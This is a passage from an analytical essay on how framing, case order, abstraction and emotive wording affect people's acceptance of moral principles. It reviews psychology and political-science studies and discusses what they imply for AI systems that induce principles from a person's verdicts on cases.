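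These are effects of context, meaning the cases people had just judged. They are not framing effects as defined earlier, because everyone read the principle in the same words. The studies matter here because a system that induces principles also shows people cases first. If the model asks the woman about the teacher and the doctor before the other three, she may judge the gossiping friend differently, and the model would then write a different principle. The order could also affect whether she accepts the finished principle. The 2012 figures are too uncertain to show how large this second effect would be, but a developer could easily vary the order from person to person and check.

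### How many people a wording moves

In most of these experiments, one group reads one version and a second group reads another. This shows whether the wording shifts the overall level of acceptance, but not how many people would have answered differently had they read the other version.

Suppose that 60 per cent of one group accept a principle in its first wording, and 70 per cent of a similar group accept it in its second. Let *x* be the share of people who would accept both. Then 0.6 − *x* would accept only the first wording and 0.7 − *x* only the second, so the share whose answer depends on the wording is

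(0.6 − *x*) + (0.7 − *x*) = 1.3 − 2*x*.

The share of people who accept both wordings, *x*, is at most 0.6, because only 60 per cent accept the first. It is at least 0.3, because 70 per cent accept the second, and the two groups add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent must be in both. The share whose answer depends on the wording is therefore between 10 and 70 per cent.

| | Accept both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Depends on wording |
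|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Most possible | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

If proportions *a* and *b* of people accept a principle under two conditions, the share whose answer depends on the condition is at least the difference between *a* and *b* and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. For the philosophers who endorsed double effect at rates of 62 and 46 per cent, the order of cases could have decided the answer for anywhere from 16 to 92 per cent.

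The lower figure is correct if the change never pushes anyone the other way. That assumption seems reasonable for "200 will be saved", which is unlikely to put many people off, but it isn't always safe. Demaree-Cotton's review includes an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich on whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save several others. When the story was about "you" instead of "Jim", the share of non-philosophers who said yes fell from 53 to 19 per cent, while among philosophers it rose from 9 to 36. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the total would have gone from 31 to about 28 per cent, so the change would have looked trivial. Different people could easily react in opposite ways to a blunt or a gentle wording of a principle.

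Comparing groups also takes more people than one might expect. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80 per cent power with the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group to tell 60 from 70 per cent is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

The first bracket combines the values for the significance level and the power, the second is the variability of yes-or-no answers in the two groups, and the denominator is the squared difference between the two proportions. A common variant of the formula gives 356, so about 355 people per group is a fair target, or 710 in all. Detecting a difference between 60 and 65 per cent would take nearly 1,500 people per group. The results that McDonald and colleagues pooled came from an average of about 178 participants each. A study that split 178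 people into two equal groups would detect a difference between 60 and 70 per cent less than a third of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

Giving both wordings to the same people shows directly whose answers depend on the wording. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis did this. Their average effect of 0.67 is not comparable with the 0.50 from studies that gave each wording to a separate group, because the first figure is calculated by dividing by how much people's changes vary, and the second by how much their answers vary.

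Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups of people cannot by itself show how extensive moral framing effects are. They tested four types of framing effect within the same participants, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some, but not all, moral judgments.

This design usually needs fewer people. In the example above, a test for paired answers would need roughly 80 participants in total if 10 per cent switch answers, and about 550 if 70 per cent do. The design has two weaknesses of its own, with opposite effects.

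People who see a principle in a second wording may recognize it and repeat their first answer to be consistent. If they do, a study that shows each person both wordings will understate how much wording matters. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found something similar in 2015. Participants answered one disaster problem worded in terms of lives saved, then a different one worded in terms of deaths. Their answers to the second problem were closer to those people usually give under the lives-saved wording.

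People also change their answers for no visible reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that researchers have rather neglected how moral judgments hold up over time. If 25 per cent of people give a different answer when they see a new wording a week later, some of them might have changed their answers anyway. To measure this, another group should see the same wording both times. If 15 per cent of that group also change their answers, the new wording accounts for only 10 of the 25 percentage points.

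Researchers can use a study of other people only to estimate how likely it is that the answer from the woman with the five confidences depended on the wording. To find out whether it did, they would have to ask her again in different words, preferably after a delay and more than once.

### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

Moral intuitionism is the view that we can be justified in certain moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote several of the studies above, has used framing effects to argue against it. Demaree-Cotton sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument as follows.

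1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.
2. Where framing effects influence moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence our moral intuitions across a wide range of circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they do.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions need confirmation by inference.

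The second premise is appealingly simple. If someone says an act is wrong under one description but not under an equivalent one, at least one of her answers must be mistaken, and we can know this without knowing which one.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise and disputes the next two. She argues that because no ordinary way of forming beliefs is free of error, the argument works only if framing changes people's judgments often enough to make them unreliable. In the studies she reviews, responses to the two versions usually differ by 20 to 30 percentage points or less. She infers that on average about 80 per cent of judgments would have been the same under the other version, and suggests that this may be good enough. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45 per cent chance of being false.

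McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not show how likely a particular person's judgment is to depend on the frame. They are right, because by the bounds above, a difference of 20 points shows only that *at least* 20 per cent of people would switch. An answer that stays the same may also be wrong for some other reason.

However, the share of people who switch is larger than the error rate that switching guarantees. Someone who switches is right under at most one of two equivalent wordings, so if she is equally likely to meet either, she is wrong at least half the time. If 20 per cent of people switch, framing by itself guarantees an average error rate of only 10 per cent, and if 70 per cent switch, 35 per cent. Framing would have to sway nine people in ten to guarantee Sinnott-Armstrong's 45 per cent. One framing effect is therefore unlikely to discredit everyone's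 judgment on a question, though it does discredit the judgment of anyone known to switch. How far several such effects add up outside the laboratory is unknown.

Intuitionists also reply that many supposedly equivalent wordings convey different information, in line with the leakage account. McDonald and colleagues answer that this has to be shown case by case, and that if truly equivalent wordings changed people's judgments, those judgments would still be unreliable. Mandel, for example, suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that if this fully explained the effect, the wording should have had the same effect whether people saw it first or second. In their 2015 study, it had less effect when people saw it second.

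Another defence, which philosophers call the expertise defence, is that the findings concern untrained people and that philosophers' intuitions are more dependable. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, raises the possibility that this defence only delayed the problem. In the 2015 study, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32 per cent when they were described as lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent of other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects, or a settled opinion about them, were no less affected by the wording. Nor were participants who had to wait fifteen seconds and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case.

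Demaree-Cotton's best reply is probably that the studies rely on strange and difficult dilemmas. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes and on matters in which people are personally involved. A rewording is unlikely to change anyone's mind about torturing a child. So it probably wouldn't change the woman's verdict on the friend who repeats a secret for fun, but it is much more likely to change her view of the fraud, which she has never considered. McDonald and colleagues would add that how much unreliability we should tolerate depends on the stakes, since moral mistakes can break up families and friendships.

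Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some moral judgments need support, not that moral judgments are unjustified. An induced principle may not provide that support, even if it appears to explain why a person's verdicts are right, because the model wrote it to fit those verdicts. If the order or wording of the cases distorted the verdicts, the principle will tend to reproduce the distortion, and the person's accepting it afterwards would not be independent evidence that the principle or the verdicts are correct.

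## Abstract and specific wordings

The wording of a principle is more abstract the less detail it includes, and more general the more cases it covers. It is vaguer the more cases there are where its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies. These properties often go together, because leaving out detail usually brings more cases under a principle, but each can vary without the others. "Never break a confidence" is abstract and very general but not particularly vague. "A nurse should not tell a patient's brother too much" is specific and covers few cases, but "too much" leaves many of them unclear. Adding detail can even make a principle more general. "Doctors and nurses must keep confidences" has more detail than "doctors must keep confidences" and covers more people.

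A model could offer the woman with the five confidences any of the wordings below, which are ordered from most abstract to most specific. For each wording, the table shows how many of her five judgments it implies, contradicts or leaves open, and what it implies about the friend who reports the fraud.

| Wording | Implies | Contradicts | Leaves open | The fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm can outweigh privacy. | 0 | 0 | 5 | open |
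| Breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong. | 5 | 0 | 0 | right |
| A doctor is right to warn a patient's brother of a lethal but treatable inherited condition. | 1 | 0 | 4 | open |

Abstract wording doesn't by itself prevent a principle from settling particular cases. "Preventing harm can outweigh privacy" neither implies nor contradicts any of her five judgments, mainly because of the word "can". It implies that preventing harm sometimes matters more than privacy but doesn't specify when. "Never break a confidence" is about as abstract, yet it implies three of her judgments and contradicts the other two.

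Five cases allow 2^5 = 32 patterns of verdicts. The most abstract wording is compatible with all 32, the most specific with 16, and the harm principle with only one. Anyone could therefore accept the most abstract wording without contradicting their verdicts on these cases, but only people who share all five of the woman's verdicts could consistently accept the harm principle. We should expect more people to accept wordings that rule out fewer patterns, even if style has no effect.

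Since these wordings are not equivalent, a difference in acceptance between them would not be a framing effect. A researcher could isolate the effect of abstraction by adding detail without changing what the principle permits or forbids. For example, "Nobody may break a confidence" and "Nobody, whether a doctor, a friend or anyone else, may break a confidence" forbid the same acts. None of the studies below makes such a comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of detail from the effect of content.

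### Democratic principles and their applications

The best-known evidence that people readily agree with abstract statements comes from a political science paper, *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960). Interviewers read five such statements to a random one per cent of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The statements included "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Agreement ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent.

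The same voters heard ten specific statements that Prothro and Grigg had derived from the abstract ones. Some were about who should vote in a city referendum. Others were about whether someone could give a speech in the city against churches and religion, or whether a Communist who had legally won an election for mayor should take office. Voters did not reach 90 per cent agreement on any of the ten, and on six, both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. A majority gave what the researchers counted as the undemocratic answer to four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee.

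The gap was smaller among highly educated voters, who gave the most democratic answers to every statement. Even so, 75.8 per cent of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects. Prothro and Grigg regard it as almost self-evident that this contradicts the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, since people who pay no tax are also citizens.

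This reasoning is less convincing for some of the other statements. The researchers treated agreement as the democratic response to the statement that the American Medical Association has a right to get doctors to vote as a bloc. But a voter could reasonably think that a bloc gives doctors *more* than an equal chance, and reject the statement because of the principle. Femia (1979) disputes the study's theoretical and empirical soundness in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*.

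Another possible explanation is that some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five abstract statements, but to only four of the ten specific ones, so this habit would exaggerate the gap. But it can't account for the whole gap, because three of those four statements, on speeches against religion, speeches for Communism and doctors voting as a bloc, were among the six that divided voters most evenly.

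Prothro and Grigg suggest that voters who would deny Communists a platform were hostile to Communists and not to free speech, which they supported in general. "The minority" brings no particular group to mind, so a voter can agree without thinking of anyone she dislikes. Similarly, the woman might accept that people should keep secrets "except to prevent serious harm" while picturing a child at risk, and never consider a business partner who could have protected himself.

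### Responsibility in general and in one case

People can also accept a general claim and reject a clear instance of it. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described an imaginary universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked one group whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for what they do, and 86 per cent said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In that group, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible.

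If nobody there can be fully responsible, then Bill can't be either. The two groups contained different people, but if a single group had answered both questions at these rates, at least 58 per cent of its members would have contradicted themselves.

Bill's story is both more detailed and more horrifying than the general question. In a further experiment, Nichols and Knobe described a particular man and act to every participant. In the same universe, 64 per cent thought that a man could be fully responsible for raping a stranger, but only 23 per cent thought so of a man who cheated on his taxes. The second figure is close to the 14 per cent who had thought that people in general could be fully responsible. Emotion therefore seems to have made more difference than detail, although the experiments do not show whether it distorted people's judgment or helped them see something that is easy to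 miss in the general question.

If someone accepts a principle and then recoils from one of its applications, they may have noticed a mistake in the principle, or they may be reacting to a vivid feature of the case that they would not, on reflection, think relevant.

### Distance and moral principles

According to construal-level theory, an influential theory in psychology, we think about things more abstractly the more distant they seem in time, space, social relationship or likelihood. This would explain why we sometimes think in principles and sometimes in details. For example, a year before a friend's wedding we think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before we think about what to wear.

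Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, applied this to morality. They proposed that people judge distant acts by their moral principles and nearby acts more by the particular circumstances, which often make the judgment less extreme. If so, distant wrongs should seem worse and distant good deeds better. Four studies supported this prediction. In one, people judged acts such as adopting a disabled child more positively when the acts were further away in time.

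Later work has not supported this idea. In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) tried to induce abstract or concrete thinking directly. In their first experiment, 34 students wrote about either why they would look after their health, to encourage abstract thinking, or how they would do it, to encourage concrete thinking. They then judged four acts, including cheating in an exam and eating a dead pet dog. On a scale from −5 to 5, condemnation averaged 2.55 after abstract thinking and 3.67 after concrete thinking, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from the theory.

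Three more experiments gave similar results, including one in which students rated good deeds less highly after thinking abstractly. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original studies with translated materials and again found the opposite of the original result. Eyal tried two of their experiments on Israeli participants. The partial results leaned towards Gong and Medin's findings but were not statistically reliable. Gong and Medin's first four experiments had only 32 to 46 students each, so the reversal is itself weak evidence. It makes the original claim uncertain, but doesn't establish that concrete thinking makes people harsher.

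The moral claim depends on the idea that distance makes people think more abstractly. A far larger project, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026), tested that idea with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants repeatedly chose between an abstract and a concrete description of the same action, such as "getting organized" or "writing things down" for making a list. The table gives the effect of distance in standard deviations, and positive figures support the theory.

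| Kind of distance | Earlier study | New result (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | no direct counterpart | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | no direct counterpart | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero. On average, it increased the number of abstract descriptions people chose by about a third of a description, out of nineteen.

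*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, attributes the project's results to flaws including inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of time. The complaint about attention is probably not decisive, because Calderon and colleagues got an almost identical estimate for time after excluding people who failed a comprehension check. Time may well have a real effect, but the large project gives little reason to expect one as big as the original.

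A side result of the project may be more useful for moral principles. The abstract descriptions were usually more pleasant than the concrete ones, and the more pleasant an abstract description was, the more often participants chose it. Each extra standard deviation of pleasantness multiplied the odds of choosing it by roughly two to five.

The comparison is between different actions, so other features of the descriptions may have contributed. Still, people may accept an abstract principle partly because abstract words tend to sound nicer.

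### Rating one principle and choosing between lists

Bell and colleagues ran a survey that is relevant to how much we can learn from a person's agreement with an abstract principle. They compared ten principles from their own system, Grounded Constitutional AI, with ten from a rerun of Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse list was mostly about style and helpfulness, with principles such as "Directly answer the user's specific request". The Grounded list included some principles of this kind but also covered truth, harm and bias.

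Fifty people each saw six principles, one at a time, and rated their agreement from one to five. Another 51 people saw both lists in full and said which they preferred.

| Question | Inverse | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Single principles: personal agreement (mean) | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| Single principles: suitable for governing AI (mean) | 4.44 | 4.39 |
| Whole lists: personal preference (people) | 10 | 41 |
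| Whole lists: preference for governing AI (people) | 10 | 40 |

Neither difference between the means was statistically significant, but 80 per cent of the second group personally preferred the Grounded list. One person had no preference about governing AI.

Average personal agreement was above four for each of the twenty principles, which left little room for one to stand out. People have no reason to object to "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user," so a high rating for it shows only that they didn't object. A yes-or-no question would probably hide even more, because it would merge mild and strong agreement. Someone who says yes to the harm principle might also have said yes to the protection principle, but this would not show up if a model presented only one of them.

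Across the two preference questions, 70 answers mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all of them favoured the Grounded list. Factual accuracy was the most common reason people gave for their preferences, but the principle requiring it ranked only tenth of twenty across all the survey's measures when people rated principles one at a time. This suggests that comparing the lists let people notice that one of them has no principle about truth, which they couldn't notice from a single principle.

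Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. That may be so, but other differences between the survey's two groups could also explain the results. One group rated single sentences while the other compared lists, and the groups contained different people. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to choose between two single principles, or to rate each list without seeing the other. The survey also cannot show an effect of wording, because the lists differed in content.

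The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the main contrast. The Grounded list was chosen by 41 of 51 people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is about 68 to 89 per cent. For the single principles, the interval for the difference in personal agreement runs from 0.30 points in favour of the Inverse list to 0.04 points in favour of the Grounded list, so any preference for the Grounded principles on that scale is probably very small. All the participants were American adults recruited online, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

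Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each list and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The researchers coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of those from the model trained on the Inverse list, compared with 11 per cent for the Grounded list. People's ratings of the separate principles were nearly equal and did not predict this difference.

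### Values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose replacing abstract value words with descriptions of what a person attends to when making a choice. They object to statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which came out of an earlier public consultation. If two people vote for it, we can't tell whether they share a value or even what either wants.

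Their alternative starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for a place that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Of these two criteria, only intimacy counts as a value, because it expresses something she cherishes.

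A language model finds such criteria by interviewing a person about meaningful choices she has made and asking what she paid attention to. It drops the criteria that were only means to an end and groups the rest into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. On this account, the word "honesty" can refer to several different values.

| Card | What the person attends to |
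|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about a claim, and the line between fact and speculation |
| Honest Exchange | Precise phrasing, and openings for the other person to contribute |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether the words feel true, and chances to speak from the heart |

Suppose a friend asks what you think of her business plan, and you strongly feel it will fail but have little evidence. Embodied Authenticity favours telling her what you feel, while Epistemic Humility favours stressing how little you know. Two people who both accept "be honest" could therefore want different answers from a chatbot.

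Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about abortion. Participants made cards and then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the map of values was fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest. These results are encouraging, but Bell and colleagues also found high approval for very ordinary principles. The figures do not show that people would have been less satisfied with abstract wordings.

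For the woman, a card might list "signs that someone has nobody else to protect him", which would point towards the protection principle, or "chances to act before the damage is permanent", which would point towards the harm principle. Her five verdicts could not distinguish between the two. But the method uses questions about choices people have made themselves, and her verdicts concern other people, so the model would need to ask about a secret she once kept or revealed. A card also lists considerations without settling how much each should count, so even a detailed one could leave all five cases open.

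### How specific a principle can be

The main argument for specific wordings is that people can see what they are agreeing to. Klingefjord and colleagues add that moral life is specific. Someone who becomes a parent or a doctor usually develops new values for that role rather than simply applying an old rule. They grant that it could work to give a model a vague word such as "good" and rely on its implicit knowledge to fill in the rest, but nobody could then inspect the model's values or check that they were better than average.

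The objection is that a wording can fit past cases so closely that it stops being a principle. A list of the woman's five verdicts would match all of them, but it would explain none and imply nothing about the fraud. A related problem in statistics is overfitting, where a model captures chance features of its data and then predicts new cases badly. "Breaking a confidence is right if a doctor or teacher does it, and otherwise wrong" also matches all five verdicts, but it implies that a doctor who gossips about patients at a party acts rightly, which the woman would surely reject.

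This example suggests that the choice of detail matters more than the amount. The speaker's profession happens to separate her "right" verdicts from her "wrong" ones. Whether anyone was in danger also separates them, and gives a reason for the difference. Her verdicts alone do not show which detail she would consider relevant.

A principle must also be able to conflict with the judgments of the person who holds it. In reflective equilibrium, a principle can lead someone to revise a judgment. A list of her own verdicts can never do this because it is so specific that it only repeats her judgments, and "preventing harm can outweigh privacy" can't either because it is so abstract that it is compatible with whatever she decides.

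In Prothro and Grigg's study, 42 per cent of the Tallahassee voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A model that fitted a principle to such answers might write one that restricted minority rights by race. That principle would match those voters' judgments better than "people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support", but it would be a worse principle. The abstract wording gives the voters a reason to reconsider their answers, and other people can use it to argue with them. The specific answers were also an unreliable guide to how people would behave. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor without obstruction from white residents.

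A developer can use both kinds of wording. A model could state the harm principle and add that it implies the friend was right to report the fraud. If the woman accepts the principle but rejects the verdict, the model should ask which she would give up, and should not record her agreement with the principle as acceptance of everything it implies.

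## Emotive words

"Betraying a friend" and "repeating what a friend told you" can describe the same act, but the first also condemns it. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), defined a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, acquired through past use, to produce feelings in people. He imagined a man calling Miss Jones, aged 59, an "old maid" in front of her. The man may mean only that she is elderly and unmarried, but she will think he is encouraging others to despise her. Stevenson thought "elderly spinster" would have described her equally well without giving offence, though "spinster" has since become insulting too.

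The man offends Miss Jones even if he means no harm, so emotive meaning doesn't depend on the speaker's purpose. Similarly, a language model writing the principle may use "betraying" only because the word is common in its training data, but a reader will still tend to disapprove of whatever the word describes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that a word's descriptive meaning is its tendency to produce beliefs. Most words have both descriptive and emotive meaning. "Courageous" leads us to believe that someone acted in spite of fear, and also to admire them. Philosophers use "thick terms" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "courageous", "cruel" and "kind". "Good" and "wrong" are thin terms, because they evaluate an act but barely describe it.

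Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, described how a persuasive definition redirects people's approval or disapproval by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotive meaning. In his example, one person says a friend lacks culture because he is poorly educated and makes few literary references. Another replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many educated people. "Culture" is still a compliment, but now for different qualities. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, calls persuasive definition a suspect form of moral argument.

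The same thing could happen to the woman with the five confidences. Suppose she accepts "never betray a trust", and a developer later defines betrayal as disclosing anything without the permission of the person who confided it. The definition sounds reasonable, but under it the teacher and the doctor, whom she thought right, probably betrayed a trust. The developer would be treating her agreement with a word as agreement with a rule she rejects.

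ICAR's *Definition (4)*, an entry on persuasive definition from a French linguistics laboratory, objects that the first speaker in Stevenson's example also relies on a definition, the traditional one, and is trying just as much to influence his companion. This seems right. A definition isn't mistaken just because it changes people's attitudes. The developer's definition is a bad account of what the woman accepted because it applies to acts she would not call betrayals.

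### Three descriptions of telling a secret

A model could write the harm principle with any of three phrases.

| Phrase | What it describes | Attitude it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Betraying a trust | Acting against someone who relied on you, whether or not you reveal anything | Strong disapproval |
| Breaking a confidence | Revealing what someone told you in confidence | Mild disapproval |
| Passing on information | Telling anyone anything | Almost none |

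Replacing "breaking a confidence" with either of the other phrases changes which acts the principle covers, as well as how favourably it describes them. "Passing on information" covers nearly everything people say to each other. Telling a neighbour when the next bus leaves prevents no serious harm, so the principle would imply that it is wrong. Anyone should reject this version because of what it forbids, even though it sounds neutral.

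"Betraying a trust" covers some acts that involve no secret, such as draining a business partner's savings, which a principle about confidences doesn't cover. The phrase may also leave out some disclosures. Many people would deny that the teacher betrayed a trust by reporting the abuse, because the report was for the pupil's sake. On that reading, the principle no longer implies that the teacher acted rightly, so it leaves one of the woman's five judgments open.

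A researcher who wanted to change only the evaluation that a principle's wording conveys could compare "passing on what someone told you in confidence", "breaking a confidence" and "betraying a confidence". These phrases describe almost the same acts but convey increasing disapproval. Their descriptive meanings will never match perfectly, and Stevenson thought that no two words have quite the same emotive meaning.

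A harsher word probably makes a strict rule such as "never betray a confidence" easier to accept. But to accept that "betraying a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm", the reader must approve of something described by a word that implies wrongdoing. Someone choosing between a strict rule and one with exceptions might therefore prefer the strict one when both contain "betray", and the one with exceptions when both contain "pass on".

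### Labels for keeping fifty cents

The clearest experiment on loaded words comes from *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019). It used a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. Participants could either keep fifty cents, leaving the stranger with nothing, or let the stranger have it all. For some, the two options were worded "steal from the other participant" and "don't steal". Others saw "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" in place of "steal". The researchers analysed the choices of 567 people, after excluding repeat entries and anyone who failed a test of the rules.

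| Selfish choice | Generous choice | Chose the generous option (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | Don't steal | 29.5 |
| Take | Don't take | about 15 |
| Demand | Don't demand | about 15 |
| Don't donate | Donate | about 12 |
| Don't give | Give | about 9 |
| Don't boost | Boost | 5.0 |

The four middle figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients. The odds of a generous choice were nearly eight times as high with "steal" as with "boost". Most of the effect came from "steal", a harsh word for the selfish choice and the only word that differed significantly from all the others. Even with "steal", about 70 per cent of people kept the money. The difference between "give" and "take" could easily be due to chance, and several earlier studies had also found no difference between those two.

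To explain the result, Capraro and Vanzo asked another 221 people how right or wrong each choice was. The wider the gap between the ratings of the generous and selfish choices under a label, the more often people in the first study had been generous under that label. The researchers also compared the labels two at a time and cited as further support that the rating gap predicted generosity at exactly the same levels of significance as the labels did. This match was inevitable because each label has only one rating gap, so when two labels are compared, testing the gap is equivalent to testing the label.

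Their better evidence is that a given difference in ratings between two labels went with about the same difference in generosity, whichever two labels were compared. But there were only six labels, and one was far from the rest, so this is still fairly weak support for the idea that moral judgments explain the effect.

In the dictator game, wording can't affect people's choices by changing what they expect the other player to do, because the stranger does nothing. It may have had that effect in earlier experiments, where people cooperated more in a game called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Those players' results depended on each other's choices, so they had reason to consider what the other player would do.

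The labels do differ in what they describe, though. Capraro and Vanzo chose them from a lexical database that defines "steal" as taking without the owner's consent, and "donate" as giving to a charity or good cause. Someone who reads "steal" may infer that the money already belongs to the stranger, which is a good reason to leave it alone. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the condemnation and the implied ownership. "Betray" has the same ambiguity, because it implies that somebody had a right to rely on you.

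The best-known survey example, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", is ambiguous in a similar way. Far more Americans say their country spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say it spends too little on "welfare". Rasinski analysed this contrast in 1989, and the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, has repeated it since. Some of the difference is probably emotive, since American politicians have often used "welfare" as a term of reproach. But some people may take "welfare" to mean cash payments to those out of work, and "assistance to the poor" to include food banks or help for disabled people. They could want more spending on one and less on the other without contradicting themselves.

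### Moral reframing

These experiments used the same loaded words for everyone, whereas moral reframing argues for a position in terms of values that its opponents already hold. For example, a campaigner might describe pollution to conservatives as a contamination of something pure. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) describes the evidence that reframing works as generally positive, but also lists several studies with null or mixed results.

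One of the mixed results comes from Day and colleagues (2014), who asked whether moral language changes people's political views or only strengthens them. They used language about harm and fairness, which American liberals tend to give more weight than conservatives do, and about loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives tend to give more weight. Participants read short statements of political positions in this language, wrote points in support of each, and then answered questions about the same issues.

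The first experiment had 569 participants and used only conservative positions. Authority language made conservatives more conservative by 0.39 standard deviations, and purity language by 0.26. Harm and fairness language did not reliably move liberals towards those positions.

In the second, with 558 people, the positions were liberal. Harm and fairness language made liberals more liberal, by 0.27 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively, and had no detectable effect on conservatives. Loyalty, authority and purity language moved conservatives towards the liberal positions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But it also moved liberals in the same direction, which we would not expect if it worked by matching the audience's values.

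The comparison group in both experiments answered the questions before reading or writing anything. People who have just argued for a position may like it more, whatever words they read. This could explain why loyalty, authority and purity language shifted everyone's views in the second experiment, but it doesn't explain as well why some other shifts occurred only among people who shared the relevant values.

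*From Self-Interest to Collective Good* (Tormos and Nastina, 2026), a survey experiment in Spain, has the same weakness. It studied attitudes to free riding, which means benefiting from something without contributing to it. The 2,023 participants, all in Catalonia, were divided into four groups. Three groups each read a different short text on how "great things can be achieved". The first text was about people following rules, as on the roads; the second was about people uniting in a common project, as the volunteers at the Barcelona Olympics did; and the third was about individuals setting aside some of society's limits, as successful entrepreneurs do. The fourth group read nothing.

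Everyone then said whether the collective or the individual should come first, and how justifiable they found five acts, including cheating on taxes and not paying fares. Both scales ran from 0 to 10.

| Text | Priority of the collective | Justifiability of free riding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 | 2.39 |
| Social order | 5.65 | 2.10 |
| Community | 4.86 | 2.12 |
| Personal autonomy | 4.69 | 2.14 |

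Tormos and Nastina expected the autonomy text to make people more tolerant of free riding. Instead, all three texts seem to have made people slightly less tolerant, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, although the autonomy result was just short of significance (p = 0.052). The three texts differed from one another by at most 0.04 of a point. The simplest explanation is that any uplifting text about achievement has this effect and the particular moral value made little difference.

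On the general question, the text about social order raised the priority people gave to the collective by nearly half a standard deviation. Its effect on their judgments of particular acts was less than a third as large. If induced principles work similarly, emotive wording could change which principle a person accepts while barely changing her verdicts on cases, so her acceptance would be a poor guide to those verdicts.

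Moral language may also affect how firmly people hold a view. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) gave Americans messages against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Some messages were about moral matters such as harm, bias or liberty, and others were about cost and efficiency. Both kinds reduced support by similar amounts compared with a neutral description, with reductions of 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations across three studies of 4,756 people in total.

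The moral messages strengthened people's sense that the issue was a matter of right and wrong by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while the practical messages slightly weakened it. In the third study, people who had read a moral message also gave up less in a bargaining game with real money (0.16 standard deviations). The messages differed in their arguments as well as their words, so we can't attribute the results to emotive meaning alone. Still, the results suggest that morally charged wording could make a principle harder to revise later without increasing support for it. That would hinder reflective equilibrium, which depends on such revision.

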